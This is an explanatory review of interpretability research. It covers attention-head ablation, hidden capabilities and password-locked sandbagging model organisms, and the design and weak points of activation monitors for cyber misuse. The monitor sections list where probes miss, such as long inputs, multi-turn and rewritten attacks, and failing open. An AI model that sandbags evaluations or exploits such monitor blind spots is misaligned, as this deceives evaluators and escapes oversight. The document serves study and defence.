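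*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used a similar ablation search, then tested more directly what the heads carried. In Qwen2.5-7B, one head in the first layer seemed a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add or subtract clock times. Ablating the head's group harmed these calculations, and probes could decode task information from the selected heads. Restoring the head's normal activation while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by ablating it.

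Quirke then copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activation carried the instruction "add", the sum should have become a more likely answer. The log-probability of the sum rose by 1.209. But it rose more, by 1.338, when the copied activation came from another prompt that asked for the same calculation as the target, so the head was not transferring the instruction to add. No head tested this way passed. The experiments covered about half of the planned combinations of model and task, and Quirke had only limited evidence that the method would detect such an instruction if a head carried one.

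### Heads that many tasks need

Bair and colleagues also found a few *universal heads*, mostly in the first two layers, which affect many tasks. Ablating one of them in Llama-3.1 8B lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 1.2%, reduced the Arithmetic score and both coding scores to zero, and lowered the general score by 37.9 points. The ablated model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and on one coding test it always wrote a function for checking whether a number is prime. Its swearing and rhyming scores hardly changed, so the head is not strictly universal.

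One of the universal heads attends overwhelmingly to a marker at the start of the text. The marker may serve as an *attention sink*, a harmless place for attention to go when nothing else is useful to attend to. This would explain why so many tasks depend on the head even if it carries no knowledge or skill.

The researchers removed universal heads from their lists before reporting the results for each capability. This makes sense if the aim is to find specialised heads, but it partly explains why the losses on general tests were small. Those tests also only require the model to choose between given answers. Disabling a head that the model needs for any long written reasoning could therefore lower its GSM8K score without much effect on its general test scores.

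A task can depend on heads that rank as most important for a different task. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads separately for classifying an object and for finding its position in a picture. The most important heads for the two tasks were mostly different, but ablating the classification heads still caused a large drop in accuracy at finding objects.

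A fair test of whether attention heads are specific to a task compares how much ablating them affects that task and another one, then makes the same comparison for random heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran this test on five heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy words. On new prompts, ablating one of these heads at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads. It also lowered the log-probability of right answers on an unrelated arithmetic task by an average of about 0.27. The gap between the two tasks was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger repeat of the experiment gave weaker evidence that it was (p = 0.274).

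GPT-2 small got every problem wrong to begin with, so accuracy would not have shown the damage to arithmetic. Huang also found that some existing code for ablating heads mistakenly zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads together. None of the five heads that seemed most important under this method were among the top five in the corrected version.

### Hazardous knowledge or multiple choice?

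A more worrying mislabelling could arise with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found no small set of heads that greatly affected it. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head was enough to reduce the scores to about the 25% expected from guessing. The results for one head in Llama-3.2 3B were:

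| Test | Intact model | Without the head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 64.5% | 23.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.1% | 24.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 40.7% | 25.6% |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 60.4% | 23.7% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K | 65.7% | 64.4% |
| Arithmetic | 68.3% | 70.5% |

Removing the head reduced scores to chance on the three WMDP tests and also on MMLU, which is mostly about harmless subjects. Bair and colleagues therefore call it a "knowledge-based multiple-choice" head and suggest that smaller models rely on heads that deal with the format of the questions. Someone who ran only the WMDP tests might conclude instead that the head holds hazardous knowledge and that removing it makes the model safer.

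Even their label may be too broad, because ARC Challenge also tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions and its score didn't fall. The tests' usual scoring methods may explain the difference. For WMDP and MMLU, the model is normally given options labelled A to D and has to predict a letter. For ARC Challenge, standard evaluation software compares the probabilities of the answers' full text. The head may therefore help the model use lettered options. It is in the first layer, where its only input is the tokens' starting vectors, so it is unlikely to retrieve facts about pathogens.

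Other research separates knowing an answer from giving its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, first choosing an option and then connecting it to a letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) introduces a synthetic task to test whether a model can handle the multiple-choice format, separately from whether it has the relevant knowledge.

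Tests that vary the format and the subject separately can help to identify what such a head does. A very easy question with lettered options, such as which option is the word "blue", requires almost no knowledge. Each account of the head predicts a different pattern of results:

| What the head helps with | Hazardous questions, lettered options | Harmless questions, lettered options | Hazardous questions, answers in words | Very easy questions, lettered options |
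| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous knowledge | Score falls | No change | Score falls | No change |
| Knowledge in general | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| Lettered options | Score falls | Score falls | No change | Score falls |

The WMDP and MMLU results rule out the first account. The ARC Challenge result favours the third, but asking the model for hazardous information in words would test this more directly. If the model still answered well, ablating the head would have made it look safer on the benchmark while leaving the dangerous knowledge available to anyone who asked an ordinary question.

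### Looking for capabilities in neurons

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a search that is less vulnerable to this problem. They studied MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of prompts with the same format but different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers. A neuron that responds only to the format activates about equally on both prompts, so it gets a low score.

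Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompts, while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points if they didn't. The contrast was strongest for language and weakest for physical and social reasoning:

| Domain of the neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
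| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect the subject of a text rather than the reasoning. GPT-2 provides some evidence against this, because it represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Direct controls for similarity of meaning also supported the view that the neurons reflect more than subject matter.

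The domains are fairly loose groupings. Within a domain, the top neurons for two tasks overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% across domains. Some tasks in the same domain are very similar, such as addition written in digits and in words, which raises the average effect within domains. The results are good evidence that large models use partly separate neurons for different kinds of task, but not that there is a single set of neurons for "formal reasoning".

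### Looking for capabilities in parameters

Others have looked for capabilities in the model's parameters. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched for the parameters that matter for coding. They multiplied each parameter by the gradient of the model's prediction error on code, which estimates how much the error would change if that parameter were set to zero. They selected the highest-scoring 0.5% of parameters and discarded any that also ranked in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia articles.

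Setting the remaining parameters to zero reduced the score on HumanEval, a Python coding test, to zero in all three models tested. Llama-3.1 8B had originally scored 62.8%, and it still scored 59.8% when an equal number of other parameters of similar size were removed instead. The code used to find the parameters was in ten languages other than Python, so the parameters must matter for more than one programming language.

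However, Llama-3.1 8B's score on the GSM8K math benchmark also fell from 81.5% to 18.0%, compared with 74.5% for the control. Kum and colleagues therefore call the parameters "code-biased" rather than exclusive to code. The parameters may also matter mainly for writing valid code, rather than for working out how to solve the problems. HumanEval runs the programs a model writes, so a model that kept getting brackets or indentation wrong would score zero even if it knew how to solve every problem. Asking the model to explain its solutions in words would help distinguish these two possibilities.

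The researchers then compressed or fine-tuned the models in seven ways and removed the same parameters again. Coding ability still collapsed in almost every case. But when they repeated the search on the altered models, it typically recovered only about 60% of the original parameters, compared with over 92% on an unaltered model. As with circuits, two searches can find rather different sets of parameters that both matter for the behaviour.

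A capability may also depend on directions that each involve many parameters. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split MLP weights into directions and ranked them by curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move along a direction. Averaged over many texts, curvature is high for directions the model uses widely and near zero for those it needs for only a few texts.

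Removing the flattest directions from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model made it recite much less memorised text. It also became worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while its logical reasoning mostly survived and sometimes improved. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic relies on specialised directions that the model uses for little else. This is compatible with Bair and colleagues' results, but it suggests that some of what arithmetic needs is spread through the MLP layers, where a search limited to attention heads would miss it.

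*SCALPEL* (2026) also treats a capability as a set of directions in the parameters. It finds these directions by training a small change to the weights until the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports that this removes capabilities while preserving general language ability. But the trained change might block a capability by altering parts of the model that don't normally carry it out, just as training an edit to almost any group of attention heads can make a model more truthful.

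### When ablation improves performance

Ablating some heads makes a model better at a task. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters. They ablated each head alone, selected the ten whose removal helped most, and tried ablating every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new questions.

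Scores improved in all 12 combinations of model and task. SmolLM3's score on Arithmetic rose the most, from 70.4% to 83.5%, and Llama-3.2 3B's rose from 68.0% to 74.3%. Many of the other gains were only one to three points. On one coding test, SmolLM3 solved eight more problems out of 500, a gain of 1.6 points that could easily be due to chance.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they prove for a very simple attention model with three heads. The model learns two tasks that require different treatment of one input, U. In task A it should ignore U, and in task B it should multiply U by a number *a*. The model can't distinguish the two tasks, so it learns to compromise by multiplying U by *a*/2.

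If *a* is 2, the model multiplies U by 1, which is too much for task A and too little for task B, and the average squared error is 1 on both. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input in one head. If the head that handles U handles nothing else, ablating it reduces the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Each task also has one useful input of its own, and each input is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, so the chance that U has a head to itself is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

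The researchers don't claim that this happens in real language models. If it does, ablating the heads that impair SmolLM3's arithmetic should make it worse at some other task, and finding that task would be good evidence for their explanation. Another possibility is that the heads make SmolLM3 more likely to begin its answer in a way that the test marks as wrong. In either case, ablation adds no knowledge, so the intact SmolLM3 probably already had most of what it needed to solve the extra problems.

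## Can a model's internals reveal an ability it does not show?

SmolLM3 became better at arithmetic when researchers ablated a few of its attention heads, so its original score had probably understated its ability. A test score is only a lower bound on capability, because a model that can solve a problem might still get it wrong if the format is confusing or it has been told to do badly. A right answer shows that the model can solve the problem, unless it guessed or had memorised the answer.

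To find ability that a model's score does not reflect, researchers can try to read the right answer from its activations when its output is wrong. They can also alter its activations or weights and see whether it then answers correctly. Success with this second approach raises the lower bound on the model's ability, though another method might still succeed where it fails.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

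Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assign words to two keys, such as "KEY1 = [apple]" and "KEY2 = [banana]", and then ask for KEY1. Long stretches of filler separate these parts, and the filler repeats "banana" 12 times. With stretches of 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B was right only 20% of the time. In 64% of its errors, it gave another word from the list of about 50 possible answers.

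The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the correct word from the model's last-layer activation. On the trials where the model had chosen a wrong word from the list, the probe was right 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 39.0% when the filler was twice as long. In a harder task, where one key received several words in turn and the model had to name the first, the probe's accuracy was 35.4% with the shorter filler and 12.4% with the longer. All these results come from one model.

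The probe learned from 400 trials labelled with the correct word. The model had to use the question to choose between two words, but the probe could have learned to pick out KEY1's word without using the question, because the question in the prompt template is about KEY1. Asking about KEY2 in half the prompts would show whether the probe's answer depends on the question.

Ordinary testing gives clearer evidence that Qwen2.5-3B can do the task. With 128 tokens of filler, it was right 99.9% of the time. Restating the correct pair every 128 tokens raised its accuracy at 1,024 tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400. But this put a copy of the answer close to the question, so it doesn't show that the model could have used the distant copy.

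Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied yes/no questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered 35% to 53% of 80 such questions correctly. A linear probe got at least 96.9% right in every model, even though the researchers had trained it only on questions whose answers agree with common sense.

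The probe did almost as well on the smallest model as on the largest, so it may be detecting something simpler than causal direction. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly overlap with the format of the question. They therefore wrote stricter questions, some of which test whether one thing directly causes another or both are effects of a common cause. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe got all of these right, but the model also answered them all correctly when asked yes or no. These results support the probe but don't show a hidden ability.

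Changing the answer format was more revealing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 98.8% when it had to choose between "A causes B" and "B causes A", compared with 26.3% on the ordinary yes/no question. The choice is somewhat easier because it rules out the possibility that neither causes the other. But the model produced these answers itself, without a probe trained on the correct answers.

Ding and Zhang also took 42 questions that this model had answered wrongly and replaced its activation at layer 27 of 28 with the activation from a matching question that agreed with common sense. This corrected 57% of the answers. But an activation so late in the model may already contain the other question's answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the right answer was present in the original run.

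### Is a decodable answer a capability?

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A probe is an extra classifier trained on the right answers, so its success shows that the model and the probe can do the task together. The probe may do part of the task itself, or read information that the rest of the model never uses. A decodable answer is a good reason to try other prompts and interventions, but it doesn't count as a capability until something gets the model to produce it.

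A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model fails to act on, but getting the model to use it can be difficult. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 45% of the hazards. A probe on its activations had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The best intervention they tried, adding a vector to the activations at layer 23, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Fixing 20 SAE features at the levels typical of caught hazards changed nothing.

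Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting one kind of measurement from another. They also report that a better program for classifying the model's replies raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45% to 73%. The probe's task may also have been easy, because a doctor wrote half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards, and the other half were real patient messages. A probe that could only distinguish the two sources would score about 83%.

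### Models with a known hidden ability

Unlike the accidental failures described so far, *sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a model concealing its true capabilities. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs, so a falsely low score could lead them to release the model with too few.

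In an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability is hidden. If an intervention leaves the score unchanged, the method may have failed, or there may have been nothing to find. Researchers therefore build *model organisms*, which have a known ability but show it only under a certain condition, such as when the prompt contains a password. They can measure the full ability with the password, then leave the password out and test whether a method brings the ability back. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score such methods by

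recovery = (score after the intervention − suppressed score) / (full score − suppressed score)

If a model scores 85% with the password, 25% without it and 70% after the intervention, the recovery is 45/60, or 0.75.

### Ablating heads that lose their connections

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose relations to other heads change when a model underperforms. They borrowed the approach from neuroscience, where researchers treat brain regions as connected if their activity varies together. In their main experiments, they simply told four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters to answer well or badly.

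1. They ran each model on the same 400 questions under both instructions and recorded every head's output at the last token of the prompt.
2. For each pair of heads, they measured how closely the outputs varied together across questions.
3. They kept the strongest 25% of pairs as connections, which gave one network for each instruction.
4. They divided the heads into communities, using activations from honest answers to a separate set of questions. For each head, they counted its connections within its own community.
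5. They ablated the heads that had lost the most of these connections under the instruction to do badly, setting their outputs to zero at the last token only.

The measure in the second step is

connection strength = −½ × sum of log(1 − ρ²)

where each ρ is a correlation between a mixture of one head's output values and a mixture of the other's. Correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.83 + 0.14 = 0.97, so strong correlations count for much more than weak ones.

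Heads had fewer connections within their communities when the models underperformed. The average fell by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points of all possible connections, whichever of four methods the researchers used to find communities. Rewording the honest instruction changed the average by at most 0.24 points. Telling the model to answer at random or to refuse also had little effect in the two models where they tried it.

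The table shows the accuracy of two of the models on the MMLU multiple-choice test when they were told to do badly. The last three rows involve training, which is discussed later in this section.

| Intervention | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Ablate random heads | 22.4% | 27.1% |
| Ablate the selected heads | 53.0% | 64.8% |
| Train adjustments to random heads | 55.1% | 49.7% |
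| Train adjustments to the selected heads | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tune the whole model | 68.1% | 63.6% |

Ablation also produced gains on school science questions and on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. In a separate run on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, Mistral had a smaller gain of 12 to 18 points, depending on how the researchers measured connections.

Niyigaba and colleagues compared the selected heads with random heads from the same layers and random heads with similar numbers of connections. In all four models, the selected heads recovered more accuracy than the average of each control. Ablating them lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. In Mistral and Qwen, random heads with outputs of similar size didn't reproduce the effect either.

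Zeroing a head can't supply the answer to a question, so the extra right answers must have come from the rest of the model. This makes the result much better evidence of a hidden ability than a successful probe. The selected heads are therefore probably not where the ability is located. They may carry the instruction to do badly, in which case ablating them makes the model ignore it. Niyigaba and colleagues say they haven't established a concrete causal relationship between the networks and sandbagging. The ablations show that the heads matter, but the lost connections could be a side effect of whatever makes the model underperform.

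Models trained to need a password are a more realistic test than models given an instruction in the prompt, which an evaluator could remove without studying any attention heads. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two password-trained models, both versions of Mistral, without using the password. As a substitute for honest behaviour, they began the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer. Ablating the heads they found this way gave accuracies of 57.6% and 51.4%, but the opening phrase alone had given 57.0% and 50.3%, so finding and ablating the heads added almost nothing.

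### Setting one coordinate

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered more of the hidden ability by changing a single coordinate of the activation. They subtract the model's average activation when it underperforms from its average when it performs well, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction v. They then replace each activation h with

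h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

where t is the average coordinate along v when the model performs well. If v = (1, 0), h = (−28, 5) and t = 68, the result is (68, 5).

Those coordinates, −28 and 68, come from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. As the researchers moved the coordinate from −28 to 68, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. Setting the coordinate to zero doesn't reach that point, and recovered only about a third of the gap on average. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit activations in such models often failed.

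Le and colleagues applied the edit at five layers in each of eleven models that needed a password. Average recovery ranged from 94% to 101%, while editing a random direction recovered almost nothing. At each layer, they set t to the same value for every question, so the edit couldn't have contained the answers. The direction also worked across subjects. For example, one based on school science questions restored answers about hazardous biology.

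In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that applying the same edit to a single layer recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. They argue that the edit has to come after the last layer that adds the signal to underperform, but before the model's answer is fixed. In one Llama model with 32 layers, editing any single layer from 11 to 19 worked. The layer where the signal grew most predicted the best layer to edit, with a correlation of 0.84. Location was therefore a much better guide to editing here than in Hase and colleagues' work on facts, perhaps because these models have a single added signal to overwrite. In another kind of test model, where many layers change the activation at once, no single-layer edit worked.

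This method is hard to use in practice mainly because it needs examples of the model performing well. Two to five pairs of examples were enough in the two models where Le and colleagues tried so few, but an evaluator might not have any. The examples also have to involve the same kind of underperformance. A direction taken from models told to do badly recovered about 0% in models trained to need a password. Nobody knows whether a model that began sandbagging on its own would have a direction like this.

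### Eliciting the ability by further training

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, and a standard method is fine-tuning on correct answers. In Le and colleagues' eleven models, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap, about the same as their edit. Unlike fine-tuning, the edit leaves the weights unchanged and needs no correct answers.

Niyigaba and colleagues also trained a version of their intervention that starts with the selected heads at zero and learns small adjustments to their outputs from four correct examples. It scored slightly higher than fine-tuning the whole model on the same examples, and its results varied much less between runs. With 16 examples, fine-tuning Qwen scored slightly higher on MMLU than the trained intervention did (73.8% against 71.5%). Training adjustments to random heads also recovered a lot, as the table above shows, so the choice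 of heads explains only part of the success. Wang and Veitch found something similar when they trained edits to make a model more truthful.

In the two Mistral models that needed a password, fine-tuning the whole model reached only 28.2% and 17.8%, well below what the simple opening phrase achieved. Taylor and colleagues had much more success with models built from Llama-3.3-70B. Training on one correct demonstration of the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. How well fine-tuning works depends on the model and the training details, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

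Training on a few examples can't teach a model most of what a broad test like MMLU covers, so a large gain suggests that the ability was already there, but doesn't show that the model was hiding it. Taylor and colleagues found that the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, perhaps because it taught them how to approach the test. Detecting concealment has proved less dependable than eliciting performance. An evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do can use the higher score without determining why the first was low.

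## How do activation monitors watch deployed models?

An *activation monitor* uses a probe to read a deployed model's activations and judge each exchange as it happens. Evaluators can spend weeks eliciting a model's abilities before its release, but a monitor has to judge exchanges immediately, perhaps millions of times a day. The best-documented monitors look for misuse, such as requests for help breaking into other people's computers.

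### One request, step by step

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe Iris Cyber Probe (ICP), a monitor that the company Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. In one of their test conversations, a user tells an AI agent that they are working on "billing offboarding", which sounds routine. Later the user asks the agent to overwrite a billing database with random data so that nobody can recover it. ICP processes the conversation like this:

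1. As Beam processes each token, ICP copies the residual stream at the entrance to layer 26, a vector of 5,120 values. It does this for the user's messages and for Beam's reasoning, commands and replies.
2. A small trained layer reduces the 5,120 values to 64.
3. A recurrent network combines those 64 with a memory of 128 values, which carries information forward from earlier tokens.
4. A weighted sum of the memory, passed through the same σ function as in an ordinary probe, gives a harm score between 0 and 1.
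5. If the score exceeds a threshold, ICP raises an alarm.

The network updates each value in the memory with

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The monitor computes z and a candidate value from the current token, then moves the old value a fraction z of the way toward the candidate. If the old value is 2, the candidate is 10 and z is 0.25, the new value is 4. When z is close to 0, the old value barely changes, so something the user wrote early on can still affect the score thousands of tokens later.

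To set the threshold, the researchers ran ICP on 3,846 harmless conversations and allowed alarms on at most 5% of them, or 192. A stricter setting allows 1%, or 38. They counted whole conversations because a single false alarm can interrupt one, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 chances to cross the threshold. The user's requests and Beam's own actions have separate thresholds because harmless requests and harmless actions get different scores.

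In the database example, ICP flagged the request, then Beam's reasoning and the command Beam wrote. The operator decides whether, after an alarm, the software stops the reply, steers the model towards a refusal, sends the conversation to a slower check or just records the alarm. ICP keeps scoring afterwards, and its score should fall if the model refuses, so that the refusal can reach the user.

Some operators have a longer chain of responses. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal monitoring system, which starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

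### Why a probe costs less than a second model

A probe needs less computation than a second language model that reads every conversation, because the probe uses activations the deployed model has already computed. The second model would have to process all the text from the beginning, and if it were as large as the deployed model, it would roughly double the total computation.

By a common estimate, a model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses about 23 billion for any one token, so it needs about 46 billion operations per token. ICP has about 350,000 parameters and needs about 700,000 operations, roughly 1/65,000 as many.

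Probes that use little compute can also be reasonably accurate. Anthropic reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. A detector made by fine-tuning the model's final layer performed better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size.

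A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and only someone with access to those activations can run it. A company that uses a model through an outside provider can check the text it sends and receives, but it can't run a probe.

### Building the probe into the serving software

Large services run models with programs such as vLLM, which process many users' requests together. This makes it hard to tell which activations belong to which user. Suppose that in one step the model reads four tokens of Ann's prompt and writes one token each for Bob and Carol. Each layer produces a table with six rows, one per token, and Bob's token is row 5. In the next step Ann's reply has begun, so the model writes one token for each user. The table now has three rows, and Bob's token is row 2.

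*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that solves this problem. The library attaches a small piece of code, called a *hook*, to each layer that a probe uses. At every step, the hook uses the program's schedule to match each row to its request and token, then sends the right rows to each request's own copy of the probe.

A monitor can easily read the wrong vector. In vLLM's implementation of Llama-style models, each layer returns two vectors that add up to the residual stream. The first is only the MLP layer's output, so a hook that copied it alone would give the probe activations quite unlike those it was trained on.

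The library can run a probe *inline* or *asynchronously*. The model waits for the result of an inline probe, which can end the request. An asynchronous probe processes activations from a queue without delaying the reply. If it falls behind, the library discards the oldest queued activations by default. If an inline probe exceeds its optional time limit, the operator can let the reply continue (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). Khatri recommends failing closed where unchecked output would be worse than a reply that is cut off.

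Even an inline probe can't stop vLLM's output immediately. The program schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so at least one more token usually appears. Requests in a batch share each step, so waiting for one user's probe delays all of them.

Alfano and colleagues measured such delays with Beam running on four GPUs and serving 64 users at once. Users received each token only after ICP had scored it. When ICP shared one of the four GPUs, Beam produced 4.8% less text per second, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving ICP its own fifth GPU reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per GPU fell by about 20% because of the extra GPU. Sharing is better for operators who are limited more by hardware than by time.

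### Google's probes for cyber misuse

In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a detailed comparison of monitor designs. They wanted to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber attacks. These prompts are hard to distinguish from legitimate requests, such as a student asking how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or a programmer asking for a review of code that attackers could exploit.

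All the probes read a single layer in the middle of the model and score each token. They differ mainly in how they combine those scores, which matters a great deal when a harmful request is surrounded by a lot of harmless text. Suppose each token of a ten-token attack scores 4, ordinary tokens score −1, and a combined score above 0 raises an alarm. The table also includes a harmless 1,000-token prompt in which one stray token scores 5.

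| How the probe combines token scores | Attack alone | Attack within 1,000 tokens | Harmless prompt with a stray token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all tokens | 4 | −0.95 | −0.99 |
| Attention (suspicious tokens count 20 times as much) | 4 | −0.16 | −0.88 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest moving average | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest average of any 10 tokens in a row | 4 | 4 | −0.4 |

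The first two methods miss the attack in the longer prompt because the ordinary tokens outweigh it. The next two find it but also raise a false alarm. The moving average raises one because it gives half its weight to the latest token, which brings the average to (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Only the last method gets all three right. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests works this way, with attention weights inside each ten-token window.

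They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its errors on two sets of validation prompts. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt had a weight of 50, and a missed attack had a weight of 5:

weighted error = (50 × false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

If one threshold gives 0.2% false alarms and 20% misses, its weighted error is 2.0%. A lower threshold with 1% false alarms and 10% misses has an error of 1.8%, so it would be the better choice. Lowering the threshold further, to 2% false alarms and 8% misses, would raise the error to 2.5%. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it prevents at least ten points of misses for each point of false alarms it adds.

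### Long and unfamiliar inputs

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then also tested them on long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly code from public repositories. The table shows some of the results. Its last column is a weighted error that also covers several other test sets.

| Method | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
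| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Highest single token | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
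| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The real probes failed in much the same way as the invented ones. The averaging and attention probes missed most long attacks, while the probes that used a moving average or the single highest token raised many false alarms on long harmless prompts. On short prompts alone, the attention probe appeared to be among the best.

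Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but required 22 times the resources, because the activations for a million tokens take so much memory. The ten-token window did nearly as well without training on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the last one they tested had a weighted error of 2.53%.

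Other unfamiliar inputs remained difficult. In conversations where the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. On attacks that another model had rewritten, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Flash probably handles such changes better because language models are trained on a far wider range of text than a probe trained on a few datasets.

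In tests by Kramár and colleagues, one version of the windowed probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, higher than both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). This contradicts their statement that it outperforms all the language models they tested. They also describe the best probes as comparable to these models, which is fairer given the wide margins of error. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

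A probe may also generalise better if the model first receives a question about what the monitor should detect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this approach, called *prompted probing*, because it needs less training data and generalises well. The model then has to process extra text for every check, and when that takes too much compute, the paper recommends training probes on SAE features, which did better than probes on raw activations.

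### Why rare harm calls for a second stage

A false alarm rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it can still swamp the real alarms if harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones:

real alarms = 100 × 0.9 = 90

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

If the service blocked everything the monitor flagged, it would interrupt about 110 harmless exchanges for every harmful one.

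A second stage, in which a language model reads the flagged exchanges, can remove most of the false alarms. The model would have to read only 10,090 exchanges, about 0.1% of the total, so the operator can use a large one. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, 81 real and 100 false alarms remain, few enough for people to check.

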